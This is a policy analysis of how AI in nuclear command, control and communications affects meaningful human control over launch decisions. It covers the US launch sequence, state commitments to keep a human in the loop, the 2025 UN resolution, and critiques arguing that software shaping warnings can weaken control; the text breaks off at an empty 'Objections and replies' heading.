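# Meaningful human control over nuclear launch when AI enters command systems

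## How a launch decision is made and where AI could enter

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, computers, command posts, links and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders to its forces. The US version consists of about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The US government is replacing many of these systems, and artificial intelligence could enter with the replacements or through the intelligence and conventional military systems that feed into NC3.

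Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. They have not agreed on definitions or limits for the AI tools. The practical meaning of "control" depends on who does what between the first sign of a missile and a launch in response. Public sources describe that sequence most fully for the United States.

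### Always and never

A nuclear command system must provide both positive and negative control. Positive control ensures that forces carry out an authorized order, even during an attack. Negative control ensures that no weapon is used without such an order, whether through accident, theft or a rogue officer. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* (2020) lists both among the system's basic purposes, and people in the field shorten them to "always" and "never".

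The two demands conflict. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), call this the always-never dilemma. Many measures that make the weapons more certain to work when ordered also make unordered use more likely, and the reverse. Their main example is predelegation, in which a leader gives subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven senior US commanders held such authority, out of fear that a surprise attack would kill the president or cut the links to the forces and leave the arsenal useless. But predelegation only works with all the links down if the commander already has everything needed to give a valid order, and the safeguard against misuse is then the commander's integrity. Coded locks on the weapons make unordered use less likely,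 but they also make the weapons less certain to work when ordered.

Feaver and Geers add a third demand, civilian control, which can conflict with both of the others. The same demands and conflicts apply to new software. A program that shortens the time from warning to response helps with "always", but if it saves that time by cutting out checks, it makes "never" harder to guarantee.

### From detection to launch

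The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes cases where the military wakes up the president from cases where the president wakes up the military. The designers of the US system had the first kind in mind, a warning of incoming missiles. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists based partly on interviews with former officials, describes how such a case would unfold.

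**Planning.** Much of the decision is made years earlier. The president issues general guidance, the Pentagon turns it into detailed instructions, and military planners match weapons to targets. Lawyers check the resulting strike options against the law of armed conflict. The options go into a book that a military aide carries near the president at all times, in the satchel known as the "football". Jimmy Carter complained that the book was too dense to use quickly, and planners cut it down to what a later aide compared to a "Denny's breakfast menu". In a crisis, the president therefore mostly picks from options that other people prepared when they had time to think and argue.

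**Detection.** Infrared satellites detect the heat of a large missile's engines almost as soon as it launches. Ground stations process the data and send it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, US Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces, and the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon. Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can detect the missile roughly ten minutes into its flight. Confirming an attack with both kinds of sensor, which rely on different physical effects, is called dual phenomenology. Reflected sunlight might fool an infrared satellite but should not fool a radar. Machines sort the data first, so people can question only what the machines pass on.

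**Assessment.** Warning crews at NORAD and Strategic Command decide what the data probably means and tell their commanders how confident they are. They also consider things no missile sensor measures, such as whether the country is already in a crisis with the supposed attacker. The crews can't veto a launch, but if they report low confidence, that may end the matter. The false warnings of 1979 and 1980 went no further than conferences among officers. If confidence is high, more senior people join the call until someone brings in the president. If a massive surprise attack appeared to be under way, a commander would probably skip the intermediate steps.

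The president joins an emergency conference with whichever military and civilian advisers the Pentagon can reach. The head of Strategic Command would probably explain the strike options. Any adviser can object, but the president need not seek or follow their advice. According to the Congressional Research Service's paper on launch authority, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch, not the "chain of command". Once the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the officer in charge at the Pentagon command center opens a separate, formal decision conference.

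**Choice.** The president has sole authority to decide, and some analysts put the time available at under ten minutes. The president can take an option from the book or ask for a new one. Planners can put together a small strike fairly quickly, with a shortened legal review, but not a large one with new aims. The president can also launch under attack, meaning after the warning but before the incoming missiles land, or wait until they have landed. As Knight-Boyle points out, a president in a hurry might order a launch before the radars confirm what the satellites reported. That would lose the protection of dual phenomenology, which depends on waiting for the second sensor.

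**Order.** The president confirms his identity with a code on a card he carries, and the command center converts his choice into an encrypted message to the forces. The code does not test whether the order is sensible. Officers at the center can ask questions and have a legal duty to refuse an illegal order, but it is unclear how effective these checks are. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that an officer who receives an unexplained order should answer "we need more information" rather than "no". The Congressional Research Service likewise expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Questions and consultation take time, which officers have if the president calls unprompted but mostly lack if missiles seem to be on the way.

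Launch crews carry out the order after checking that it is authentic. This check confirms where the order came from but doesn't let them test the warning behind it. On land, the two officers in each crew turn their keys together, which counts as one vote. Five crews share a squadron of 50 missiles, and two votes are enough to launch them, so the missiles would still launch if the other six officers refused. A submarine launch reportedly needs four people. Land-based missiles can launch about two minutes after the order arrives, and nobody can recall a missile after launch, although bombers can turn back.

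People near the start of the process have the most room to act on doubt. A warning officer who distrusts a radar track can quietly stop the process, but a missile officer who distrusts the president's order probably cannot. The early stages also depend most on computers.

### Rules, classifiers and language models

Automation in nuclear warning is about seventy years old. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) traces it from SAGE, a 1950s air defense network whose computers processed radar data and guided interceptors, through the early missile warning radars, which filtered clutter automatically, to 1970s satellites whose software picked missile plumes out of the background. These systems were all rule-based. Programmers wrote the instructions, so an engineer could in principle follow an alarm back through them to see what had set it off.

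In machine learning, by contrast, engineers show a system many examples, and it adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its outputs fit them. It then applies those numbers to new data. A classifier trained this way might separate a missile from space debris more accurately than any hand-written rule. But Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), stresses that a person who inspects the numbers generally cannot turn them back into understandable rules, and that the system learns correlations, not causes. Nobody has data from a real large-scale nuclear attack, so missile-warning systems have to be trained on test launches and simulations.

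Large language models are machine learning systems that train on huge amounts of text and produce text in reply. They can summarize intelligence reports, draft assessments or recommend a course of action. Any of these kinds of software can serve as decision support, which gathers, filters or interprets information, or recommends an action, while a person formally decides.

The table gives the position at each stage as far as public American sources go.

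| Stage | Rule-based automation | Machine learning | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | In use for decades | Under exploration, to tell real threats from debris or reflected sunlight | No public sign |
| Assessment | In use, to combine satellite and radar data | Under exploration, to merge data from many sensors | Possible indirect influence through intelligence reports |
| Conference and choice | In use, in communications | Discussion only: modeling an adversary's reactions, adapting strike plans | Discussion only: summaries and options |
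| Order | In use, to encrypt and relay messages | Discussion only: routing messages around jamming | No public sign |
| Execution | In use, in launch computers | Discussion only: checking that orders are authentic | No public sign |

Lin writes that the public does not know how any country uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command. He also knows of no serious proposal to let a computer make the launch decision.

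Statements about what governments intend are hard to reconcile. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state meant to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's best-known machine learning project, so his view carries some weight. Yet six months earlier General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, had told the Senate that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", and had spoken of opportunities for "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". The word "directly" may reconcile the two statements. The safest reading for the period up to January 2026 seems to be Hays's, that Strategic Command has started exploring AI and the United States has made no explicit policy decision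 to put it at the critical decision points.

Shanahan worries instead about AI spreading into neighboring systems, which he regards as all but certain. US agencies were already piloting language models when he wrote. An analyst might use one to prepare a report on troop movements, for example, and that report might influence a nuclear assessment some steps later without anyone at the conference knowing that a model was involved. He judged the models of 2025 too brittle and opaque for nuclear intelligence work. Models have since become far more capable, which weakens his objection about brittleness more than the one about opacity, and probably makes their use in such reports more likely.

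### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually describe the human role in terms of a loop. A human is *in the loop* if the system cannot proceed until they act. A human *on the loop* watches the system and can step in only to stop it. When the human is *out of the loop*, the system runs without human action or supervision.

The US Department of Defense adopted its definition of "in the loop" in 2012 for weapons that select and engage targets, such as an air defense battery. It is fairly easy to tell whether a person is in the loop for such a weapon, because the battery either needs a person's approval to fire or it doesn't. A nuclear launch involves a series of judgments, and the human role can differ from one to the next. For example, the president may be in the loop for the order while a warning officer is only on the loop for the assessment and nobody sees the signals that a filter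 removed.

Lin considers the extreme case, in which software runs the entire chain from satellite and radar data to a confident recommendation, with no people in between, and the national leader then says yes or no. This meets the requirement for a human in the loop, but the leader must decide using only the information the software supplied. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output and miss what it does not flag.

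### Meaningful human control

Cases like Lin's are the reason for a more demanding phrase, "meaningful human control." It comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where the British campaign group Article 36 brought it into use in 2013. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes developed the idea in a briefing for a 2016 United Nations meeting of experts in Geneva. The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out cases where a person presses "fire" whenever a computer indicates a target, without really understanding the situation.

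The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact content in 2018, with two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. If those reasons or facts changed, its behavior would change with them.
- *Tracing*: it is possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person, among those who design or operate it, who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

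A system can fail both conditions even with a person in the loop. At least in theory, it could also meet both without anyone approving each step, which is one reason the account is controversial.

In a launch decision, tracking requires that a warning system would report something different if there were no attack, including in circumstances its builders never imagined. Tracing requires someone in the chain to have both understanding and responsibility, and it is not obvious that anyone does. The president has the authority to launch but is unlikely to know how a classifier fails. The engineers who do know are not on the call, and with machine learning even they may be unable to explain a particular output.

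Governments disagree about the phrase itself. Pakistan has endorsed "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use, while Russia opposes putting the term into international agreements because it has no clear definition in law. For nuclear launch a reasonable working sense is control in which a person can understand, question and refuse, and not merely approve. The exact conditions remain in dispute, and the dispute divides roughly into four views:

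- The official view is that human control exists as long as a human makes the decision to use nuclear weapons and humans carry it out.
- A second view holds that control depends on what reaches the decision-maker, so that software which shapes the warning can weaken control without ever touching the launch order.
- On a third view, automation can preserve or even extend human control, for instance by catching errors or by keeping communications open under attack.
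- The fourth view is that the few minutes available and the sole authority of one leader matter more than AI does.

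## The official view: a human makes and carries out the decision

Under the official view, software can do much to support a nuclear launch decision and its execution, but a human must make the decision and carry it out. Governments mostly state this position in a sentence without arguing for it. Two former US officials, Chris McGuire and Pranay Vaddi, defend it in *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast conversation. McGuire worked on nuclear policy at the State Department and later served in the White House, and Vaddi was senior director for arms control on the National Security Council staff.

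### The case for a rule about the decision

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. McGuire thinks a human has to decide whether to use one again because doing so could set off consequences nobody wants. The design of the US system supports applying this rule to the launch order. Missiles are supposed to launch only on an order, so a mistake by a sensor, a program or a warning crew leads to a strike only if someone acts on it and gives the order. Requiring a human to make that decision guards against all earlier errors, including unforeseen ones, and the rule doesn't need rewriting whenever the software changes. It also leaves an identifiable person responsible.

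In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". When McGuire suggested a similar line at the White House that year, Pentagon officials found it strange and asked why anyone would do such a thing. McGuire says the line got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the administration's main public statement of nuclear policy, almost because the Pentagon had more important issues to deal with.

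A short rule about who decides is much easier for rivals to accept than one about which programs may run inside a command system, because it does not require them to reveal anything about their warning software or war plans. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said that Washington "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*. Six months later Presidents Biden and Xi made one. Vaddi wouldn't call it an agreement, but he counts it as a win when both governments publish the same sentence after a meeting.

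The rule also allows useful tools. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong", because he expects AI throughout the command system and large benefits for early warning. Vaddi suggests that faster detection might give a president more time, and that during a nuclear war software could track which targets had already been destroyed. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who in March 2026 described AI and machine learning as "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". Two months later the Trump administration repeated the promise to keep a human in the loop, which on the official view is consistent with that statement.

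This is a good argument against a machine that launches by itself, the danger the commission had in mind, but it does less to address the risk that a machine will give people misleading information. A single checkpoint works only if the person there can tell a sound warning from a bad one, and critics argue that software may have already made that judgment before the president joins the call.

McGuire also reads the rule narrowly, as covering only the *initial* decision to use nuclear weapons. Once a nuclear war has begun, he expects AI to make many decisions, potentially including decisions on further nuclear use. Vaddi imagines a president, about thirty years from now, approving one strike option, after which autonomous systems already in the region find and hit their targets without separate approval. The United States has no such nuclear delivery system today. McGuire would be comfortable,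 for the foreseeable future, with a second bright line against fully autonomous nuclear weapons, but no existing commitment explicitly draws one.

### What each state has promised

The Arms Control Association has collected the public commitments. The table gives their key words in order of date, with Pakistan's undated statement last.

| Commitment | Date | Key words | What humans must control |
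|---|---|---|---|
| British defense AI strategy | June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | The weapons, at all times |
| US-UK-French working paper | August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | Steps before and after the decision |
| US Nuclear Posture Review | October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for the same critical actions | The same steps, for decisions to start and to end nuclear use |
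| Biden-Xi statement | November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| Section 1638 of the US defense act | Fiscal year 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Steps after the decision |
| Chinese white paper | November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons systems, to prevent unauthorized actions |
| Indian statement in Geneva | February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Decisions, apparently not only on use |
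| US report to the NPT conference | May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Steps before and after the decision |
| Russian report to the NPT conference | 2026 | Human judgment plays "a decisive role" | The nuclear field in general |
| French report to the NPT conference | 2026 | Refers back to the August 2022 paper | As in 2022 |
| Pakistani statement to the UN | Undated | "meaningful human control" | Decisions on use |

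Vaddi remembers the US as the first of the five recognized nuclear powers to make this statement, with Britain and France following later in 2022. But Britain published its document in June, before the joint paper in August and the US review in October.

The word "informing" makes the biggest difference because, read literally, it extends the promise beyond the decision to warning and assessment, and perhaps even to the strike options that planners write years ahead. The Biden-Xi sentence covers only the decision, and Vaddi calls it "much simpler, less expansive".

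Section 1638 is also narrow because Congress took the president's decision as given, and the clause on human action protects only the steps that carry it out.

Two hypothetical cases show how these standards differ. In the first, software sorts the satellite data, writes the assessment and ranks the strike options, and nobody checks its work. The president picks the top option, and officers and crews carry it out. This satisfies the Biden-Xi sentence, because a human decided, and the human-action clause of section 1638, because humans executed the order. It breaches the 2022 working paper if sorting, assessing or ranking is "critical to informing" the decision, as at least one very likely is. In the second case, people check the warning and the president decides, but software sends the order and fires the missiles without a crew. This satisfies the Biden-Xi sentence but breaches the other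 two.

The American wording has also changed slightly. The 2022 review promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The 2026 report promises one "in all cases" for informing and executing them, without mentioning critical actions. The new wording could be broader, since it no longer exempts minor steps, or weaker, since one human somewhere in the process might now be enough. The change may also be only editorial. Two administrations of opposing parties have now made the promise, which suggests that it is somewhat durable.

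China's white paper has a different emphasis. It says humans should take "the ultimate responsibility" and presents human control as a way to prevent unauthorized actions, which is close to negative control. Russia's wording has the widest scope and is the least specific. A "decisive role" for human judgment, with strict oversight by the top leadership, is compatible with almost any division of labor between people and machines short of full automation.

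### Why Russia rejects "meaningful human control"

Russia accepts human control in principle. In comments to the United Nations in December 2024, it described human control over weapons that use AI as "an important constraint" and treated the human decision-maker as responsible for the use of force. It also said that states can exercise control in more than one way.

Russia's complaint that "meaningful human control" lacks a clear legal definition is fair, since even supporters of the phrase dispute its conditions. But Russia also opposed "context-appropriate human control and judgement", "forms and degree of human involvement", and technical terms including predictability, traceability and explainability. A definition of meaningful human control would probably need several of these. Rejecting both the phrase and the concepts that could define it leaves each government to judge its own arrangements.

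The Russian comments concern military AI in general, and Russia has taken a similar position in negotiations on conventional weapons. In November 2026, its opposition weakened the outcome of UN talks on autonomous weapons, according to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The talks ended with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028.

### The General Assembly resolution

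On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico had proposed it. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole, including those that contain AI. It urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice and rule out systems able to "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Governments would report on their measures voluntarily, and the resolution is not legally binding.

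The demand goes beyond the official view because it applies to the systems as well as the decision. In the preamble, member states also voice concern that AI could distort the setting in which leaders decide and shorten their time to respond.

No nuclear-armed state voted in favor. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) summarize the reasons in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly took it up. Pakistan objected that the text ignored risks outside command systems, as well as differences in how nuclear states run those systems and what they disclose about them.

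In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), the three Western powers jointly objected that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and repeated their own commitment on "informing and executing". They were right that the text omits some potential benefits, since it lists only those for disarmament, such as better verification and transparency, and doesn't mention better missile warning. Some supporters of the resolution do see such benefits. In Karim's *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (2026), the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto warns of the dangers of faster decisions but also acknowledges that AI might identify threats more accurately.

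The Western vote is therefore poor evidence that these governments want machines to decide, since they have already promised much of what the resolution covers. More likely, they were reluctant to let states without nuclear weapons set terms for command systems. Mennesson and Harjani suggest a similar motive, that the nuclear states wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create.

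The United States was blunter about a companion resolution on military AI in general, which the Assembly passed by 167 votes to 5. It had voted for a similar text in 2024. This time its delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

### Diplomacy and legislation in 2026

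Resolution 80/23 placed AI in nuclear command on the provisional agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session, where any successor text would come up. Other meetings that year produced little on the subject. In June, UN members held a three-day exchange in Geneva on military AI, which the United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that many participants insisted that humans must make decisions on nuclear use, but that most of the discussion concerned conventional warfare.

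A separate series of summits on responsible military AI had more success in 2024, when the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed an outcome document containing the "informing and executing" language. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that only 35 of 80 states signed the recommendations at the next summit, in Spain.

The main forum for the recognized nuclear powers is the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows five states to have nuclear weapons and bars its other members from having them. *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026) reports that the 2026 conference failed and that its president later called this "not surprising". *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (Arms Control Association, 2026) records that the conference also failed to address the link between AI and nuclear weapons.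 The promises that the United States, Russia and France made for the conference therefore remain separate national statements.

At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those countries boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

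Section 1638 is the only US statute in the Arms Control Association's July 2026 survey of commitments. It is a mildly worded statement of policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of human action. The Pentagon has chosen to conduct a "nuclear strategy review" instead of a formal Nuclear Posture Review, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*. The document that contained the 2022 promise may therefore have no direct successor, which makes the 2026 report to the NPT conference more important as a statement of current policy.

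### What the commitments leave undefined

The broadest promises depend on the word "critical", and the published wording gives no test for it. A president's order is clearly critical. It's less clear whether a filter is critical if it discards faint signals before a warning officer sees them, or whether a language model's summary of troop movements is critical if it reaches the emergency conference third-hand. Each government can decide for itself what counts, and other governments have no agreed way to check.

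"Informing" is just as vague. The commitments don't distinguish between an officer who compares raw radar and satellite data and one who reads a machine's conclusion aloud, since both are involved in informing the president. In past practice, a human in the loop verified and analyzed what the command systems reported, dealt with technical faults and made the launch decision, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024).

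The American wording is also unclear about which strikes in a war require a human decision. It covers decisions to "initiate" and "terminate" nuclear use, which could mean every strike or only the first and the last. McGuire's reading, in which machines may take over some decisions after the first, would fit the narrower meaning. The Biden-Xi sentence has the same ambiguity, since "the decision to use nuclear weapons" could be one decision or many.

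In Resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly demanded "control and oversight" without defining either word. Mennesson and Harjani list defining both terms as work still to do, along with finding a way to hold people accountable inside systems that states keep secret.

Most of the commitments also set no standard for the quality of the human decision. They don't specify a minimum time for it or require that the person understand the warning or be able to question it.

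## The view that control depends on what reaches the decision-maker

Critics of the official view agree that a human should give the launch order, but they think control also depends on what information reaches that human. A president deciding on a launch cannot check for himself whether missiles are coming. He has only the assessments, advice and strike options that other people and their machines have prepared.

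### The upstream argument

The argument concerns the steps upstream of the decision, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. A leader with only minutes to decide chooses from the evidence and options in front of him.
2. Software that selects, ranks or words the evidence affects which choice looks reasonable.
3. If nobody can check the software's work in time, the decision will tend to follow its output, whether or not the output is right.
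4. A leader can therefore hold launch authority and still not control the outcome.

During a crisis, a program that merges satellite and radar data might discard a faint radar return that doesn't fit the pattern of an attack, even if that return is the only clue that a sensor is faulty. It might list retaliation above waiting for confirmation. Or it might write "attack assessed with high confidence" where a careful analyst would have written "consistent with an attack, not yet confirmed by radar". In each case the president could still refuse to launch, but he would see less reason to.

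Most of the disagreement is about step 3. If a warning officer can find and correct the program's mistakes before the emergency conference, the program has probably only helped. Experiments on reliance can measure how often people catch such mistakes.

Software can also detect a launch correctly but misinterpret it. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, points out that deciding whether a launch is a real threat requires political and military context that an AI system may lack. Its assessment could then influence a decision without conveying the relevant uncertainties. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, also worry that current AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis.

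### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

Saltini and Pan (2024) argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that preventing a machine from launching by itself "does little to reduce the real risks of unintended nuclear launches". They list four weaknesses of current AI: it can make false claims confidently, its reasoning is opaque, attackers can tamper with it, and its outputs may not match what its users want. All four remain when a person makes the final decision. That person can also err when the system works properly, by trusting it too much or by distrusting a correct warning. Saltini and Pan conclude that promises of human control give a false sense of security and that a command system should instead be judged by its probability of accidental launch.

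In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026) objects to the phrase "in the loop" itself. He is writing about conventional targeting, but his example of adaptive cruise control applies well to nuclear command. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only supervises, and so is "on the loop", if the process is keeping a set distance from the car ahead. Whether a human is in the loop therefore depends on how the process is defined. Like most of the official commitments, the phrase also sets no standard for the quality of the human's involvement.

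DiNapoli cites a 2024 White House framework that prohibited agencies from using AI intended to remove a human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. A program that left officers with little to do but agree might still be allowed, because nobody intended to remove them.

### Extended meaningful human control

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) give the most developed version of the upstream view in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, which extends meaningful human control from autonomous weapons to decision support. One reason to have a human in a weapon system is as a fail-safe, to catch errors the machine can't. A person who approves every step but has no real chance to find an error does not serve that purpose. Amoroso and colleagues call this arrangement a "procedural façade of control".

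Their nuclear example is early warning. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, and supporters of AI hope that faster processing will leave more of that time for the decision. Amoroso and colleagues think this hope overlooks the time people need to check the output, for three reasons:

- A system's accuracy in tests is an average. It does not tell an officer whether this particular warning is one of the rare mistakes.
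- Researchers who deliberately try to fool machine learning systems have found errors that a human observer would easily avoid. Early-warning software might make errors of the same kind.
- To judge whether an output is right, people may need to know the reasons for it, and opaque systems make those reasons slow or impossible to find.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that software cuts the processing of a warning from four minutes to one, but officers then need five minutes to check the result instead of two. The three extra minutes of checking cancel the three minutes saved. Officers have to check warnings from older software too, so only the extra checking time reduces the time AI saves. The three reasons make some extra time likely, but the chapter does not measure it and concludes only that checking "may offset" the gain.

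The paper's other example is Israel's reported use of AI to pick bombing targets in Gaza, where commanders created the time pressure. According to anonymous sources cited by the magazines +972 and Local Call, the software raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. If these accounts are accurate, the people who approved each strike had little control over it. Nuclear warning crews face no such quota, but a missile's flight time could rush them just as much.

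Amoroso and colleagues require that human decision-makers be able to assess whether the system has interpreted its sensor data correctly, form a considered judgment about its recommendations, evaluate the likely effects of acting on them, and filter its information and advice. To make this possible, they propose interfaces that slow people down at high-stakes points, a clear division of responsibility along the chain of command, and training in "reflective skepticism". They would prefer to put these requirements in a treaty or, failing that, in national doctrine and military manuals.

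No single person in a nuclear command system is likely to meet all four requirements. A warning officer might be able to assess a sensor reading, while the president must weigh the effects of a strike. The division of responsibility therefore matters, because each has to know what the other has and hasn't checked.

### The boundary of nuclear command

If control depends on the information that reaches the decision-maker, someone has to decide how far back to trace that information. Shanahan, the retired general who expects AI to spread into neighboring systems, explains that this is difficult because US doctrine defines nuclear command and control so broadly. The doctrine separates nuclear command and control (NC2), the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, from NC3, the means of exercising it. NC2 has five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation,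 making decisions and directing the forces. Monitoring includes gathering and assessing information on "worldwide events of interest", which could cover almost anything an intelligence agency does.

It is also unclear which equipment counts as part of NC3. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, Shanahan writes, and a "staggering number" of other networks, sensors and platforms feed into them or could do so. The boundary is even less clear in some other nuclear-armed states, and new projects may blur it further. According to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Such a tool would serve both missile warning and general intelligence.

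In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, given in Washington a year after his article, Shanahan (2026) said that the most consequential risks may come from AI speeding up decisions, shaping "what commanders believe to be true" and increasingly acting on people's behalf, rather than from giving it authority over the weapons.

Isabelle Williams took a similar position that month in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. She wrote that it is unclear what meaningful human control is if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has shortened decision time so much that they have to rely on it to keep up. In the second case, a leader may know that the assessment could be wrong and still have no practical alternative. Williams also wrote that the people who build frontier models generally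 don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. That makes it hard to find anyone who can judge the whole chain.

Williams cites conventional wars, including those in Ukraine and Iran, as evidence that armed forces already use AI in these upstream roles. Agahi warns against relying on AI assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence, citing the strike of 28 February 2026 on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. The US military used AI to identify potential targets in the Iran war, but this alone doesn't establish that AI caused the mistake.

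### Conditions on the use of AI

One remedy is to allow AI upstream but set conditions on its use. Taken together, the proposals suggest four:

- *Traceable evidence.* Shanahan wants explicit disclosure, at a minimum, whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports the development of nuclear options. Disclosure would not make the assessment correct, but it would tell people what to question.
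- *Stated uncertainty.* A warning should come with whatever speaks against it, such as a missing radar confirmation. A general accuracy figure is not enough, because it describes the system's past performance and not the warning at hand.
- *Time to question.* The interfaces that Amoroso and colleagues propose would slow people down where a mistake would matter most.
- *A route to the raw data.* One safeguard that Saltini and Pan describe is an operator who double-checks the source data from the early-warning system. At a workshop of the European Leadership Network, a think tank, experts from the five recognized nuclear powers also wanted separate warning systems that do not depend solely on the same AI data sources.

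These conditions can conflict. Examining raw data takes time and adds to the information overload that Slovic and Lin fear. It might be sensible to give the raw data to warning crews and only the conclusion and the main doubts to the president. Time is harder to provide, because an interface that makes an officer pause does not delay the missiles. If people cannot meet the conditions before the missiles land, a government has to leave the software out, wait to decide until after impact, or accept weaker control. Amoroso and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it seems to follow from their requirements.

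### Excluding some AI

The other remedy is to keep some kinds of AI out of certain functions altogether. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, calls on the five recognized nuclear powers to agree on a moratorium. It would cover high-risk models, especially large language models and others based on deep learning, which is machine learning with many layers of artificial neurons. Saltini would rate each model for transparency, reliability and other technical properties, and then consider how much autonomy it has and where in NC3 it would go. She sorts the possible uses by impact:

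| Impact | Examples |
|---|---|
| Low | Monitoring the health of systems, finding communication paths, training |
| Moderate | Analyzing sensor data, cyber defense, logistics |
| High | Suggesting courses of action in a crisis, spotting preparations for a launch, identifying targets |
| Very high | Autonomous retaliation |

The moratorium would apply to the highest-risk areas. But if control depends on what reaches the decision-maker, a risk rating of "moderate" seems too low for the analysis of sensor data, since a filter that discards the wrong signal can mislead everyone who relies on its output.

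The moratorium would last until the models become "entirely interpretable" and developers have resolved the models' other technical risks. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, writes that no current technique makes large models interpretable without some loss of performance. A state could accept that loss and use a weaker but more interpretable model, but for the most capable models the moratorium looks more like an open-ended ban.

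Saltini seems to have become less attached to exclusion. In a 2024 article, she and Pan object that rules against certain frontier systems are not technology-neutral and do not guarantee a lower risk of accidental launch. The 2025 brief favors AI in narrow functions with backup systems and human oversight. Shanahan takes an intermediate position. He sees clear value and little risk in uses such as warhead design and weapon safety, and would prohibit AI outright only where thorough study finds that the combined effects are too dangerous.

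Exclusion would also require some trust between rivals. But Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that states may find it easier to agree on AI in the nuclear domain than on other nuclear or AI questions.

### Objections and replies

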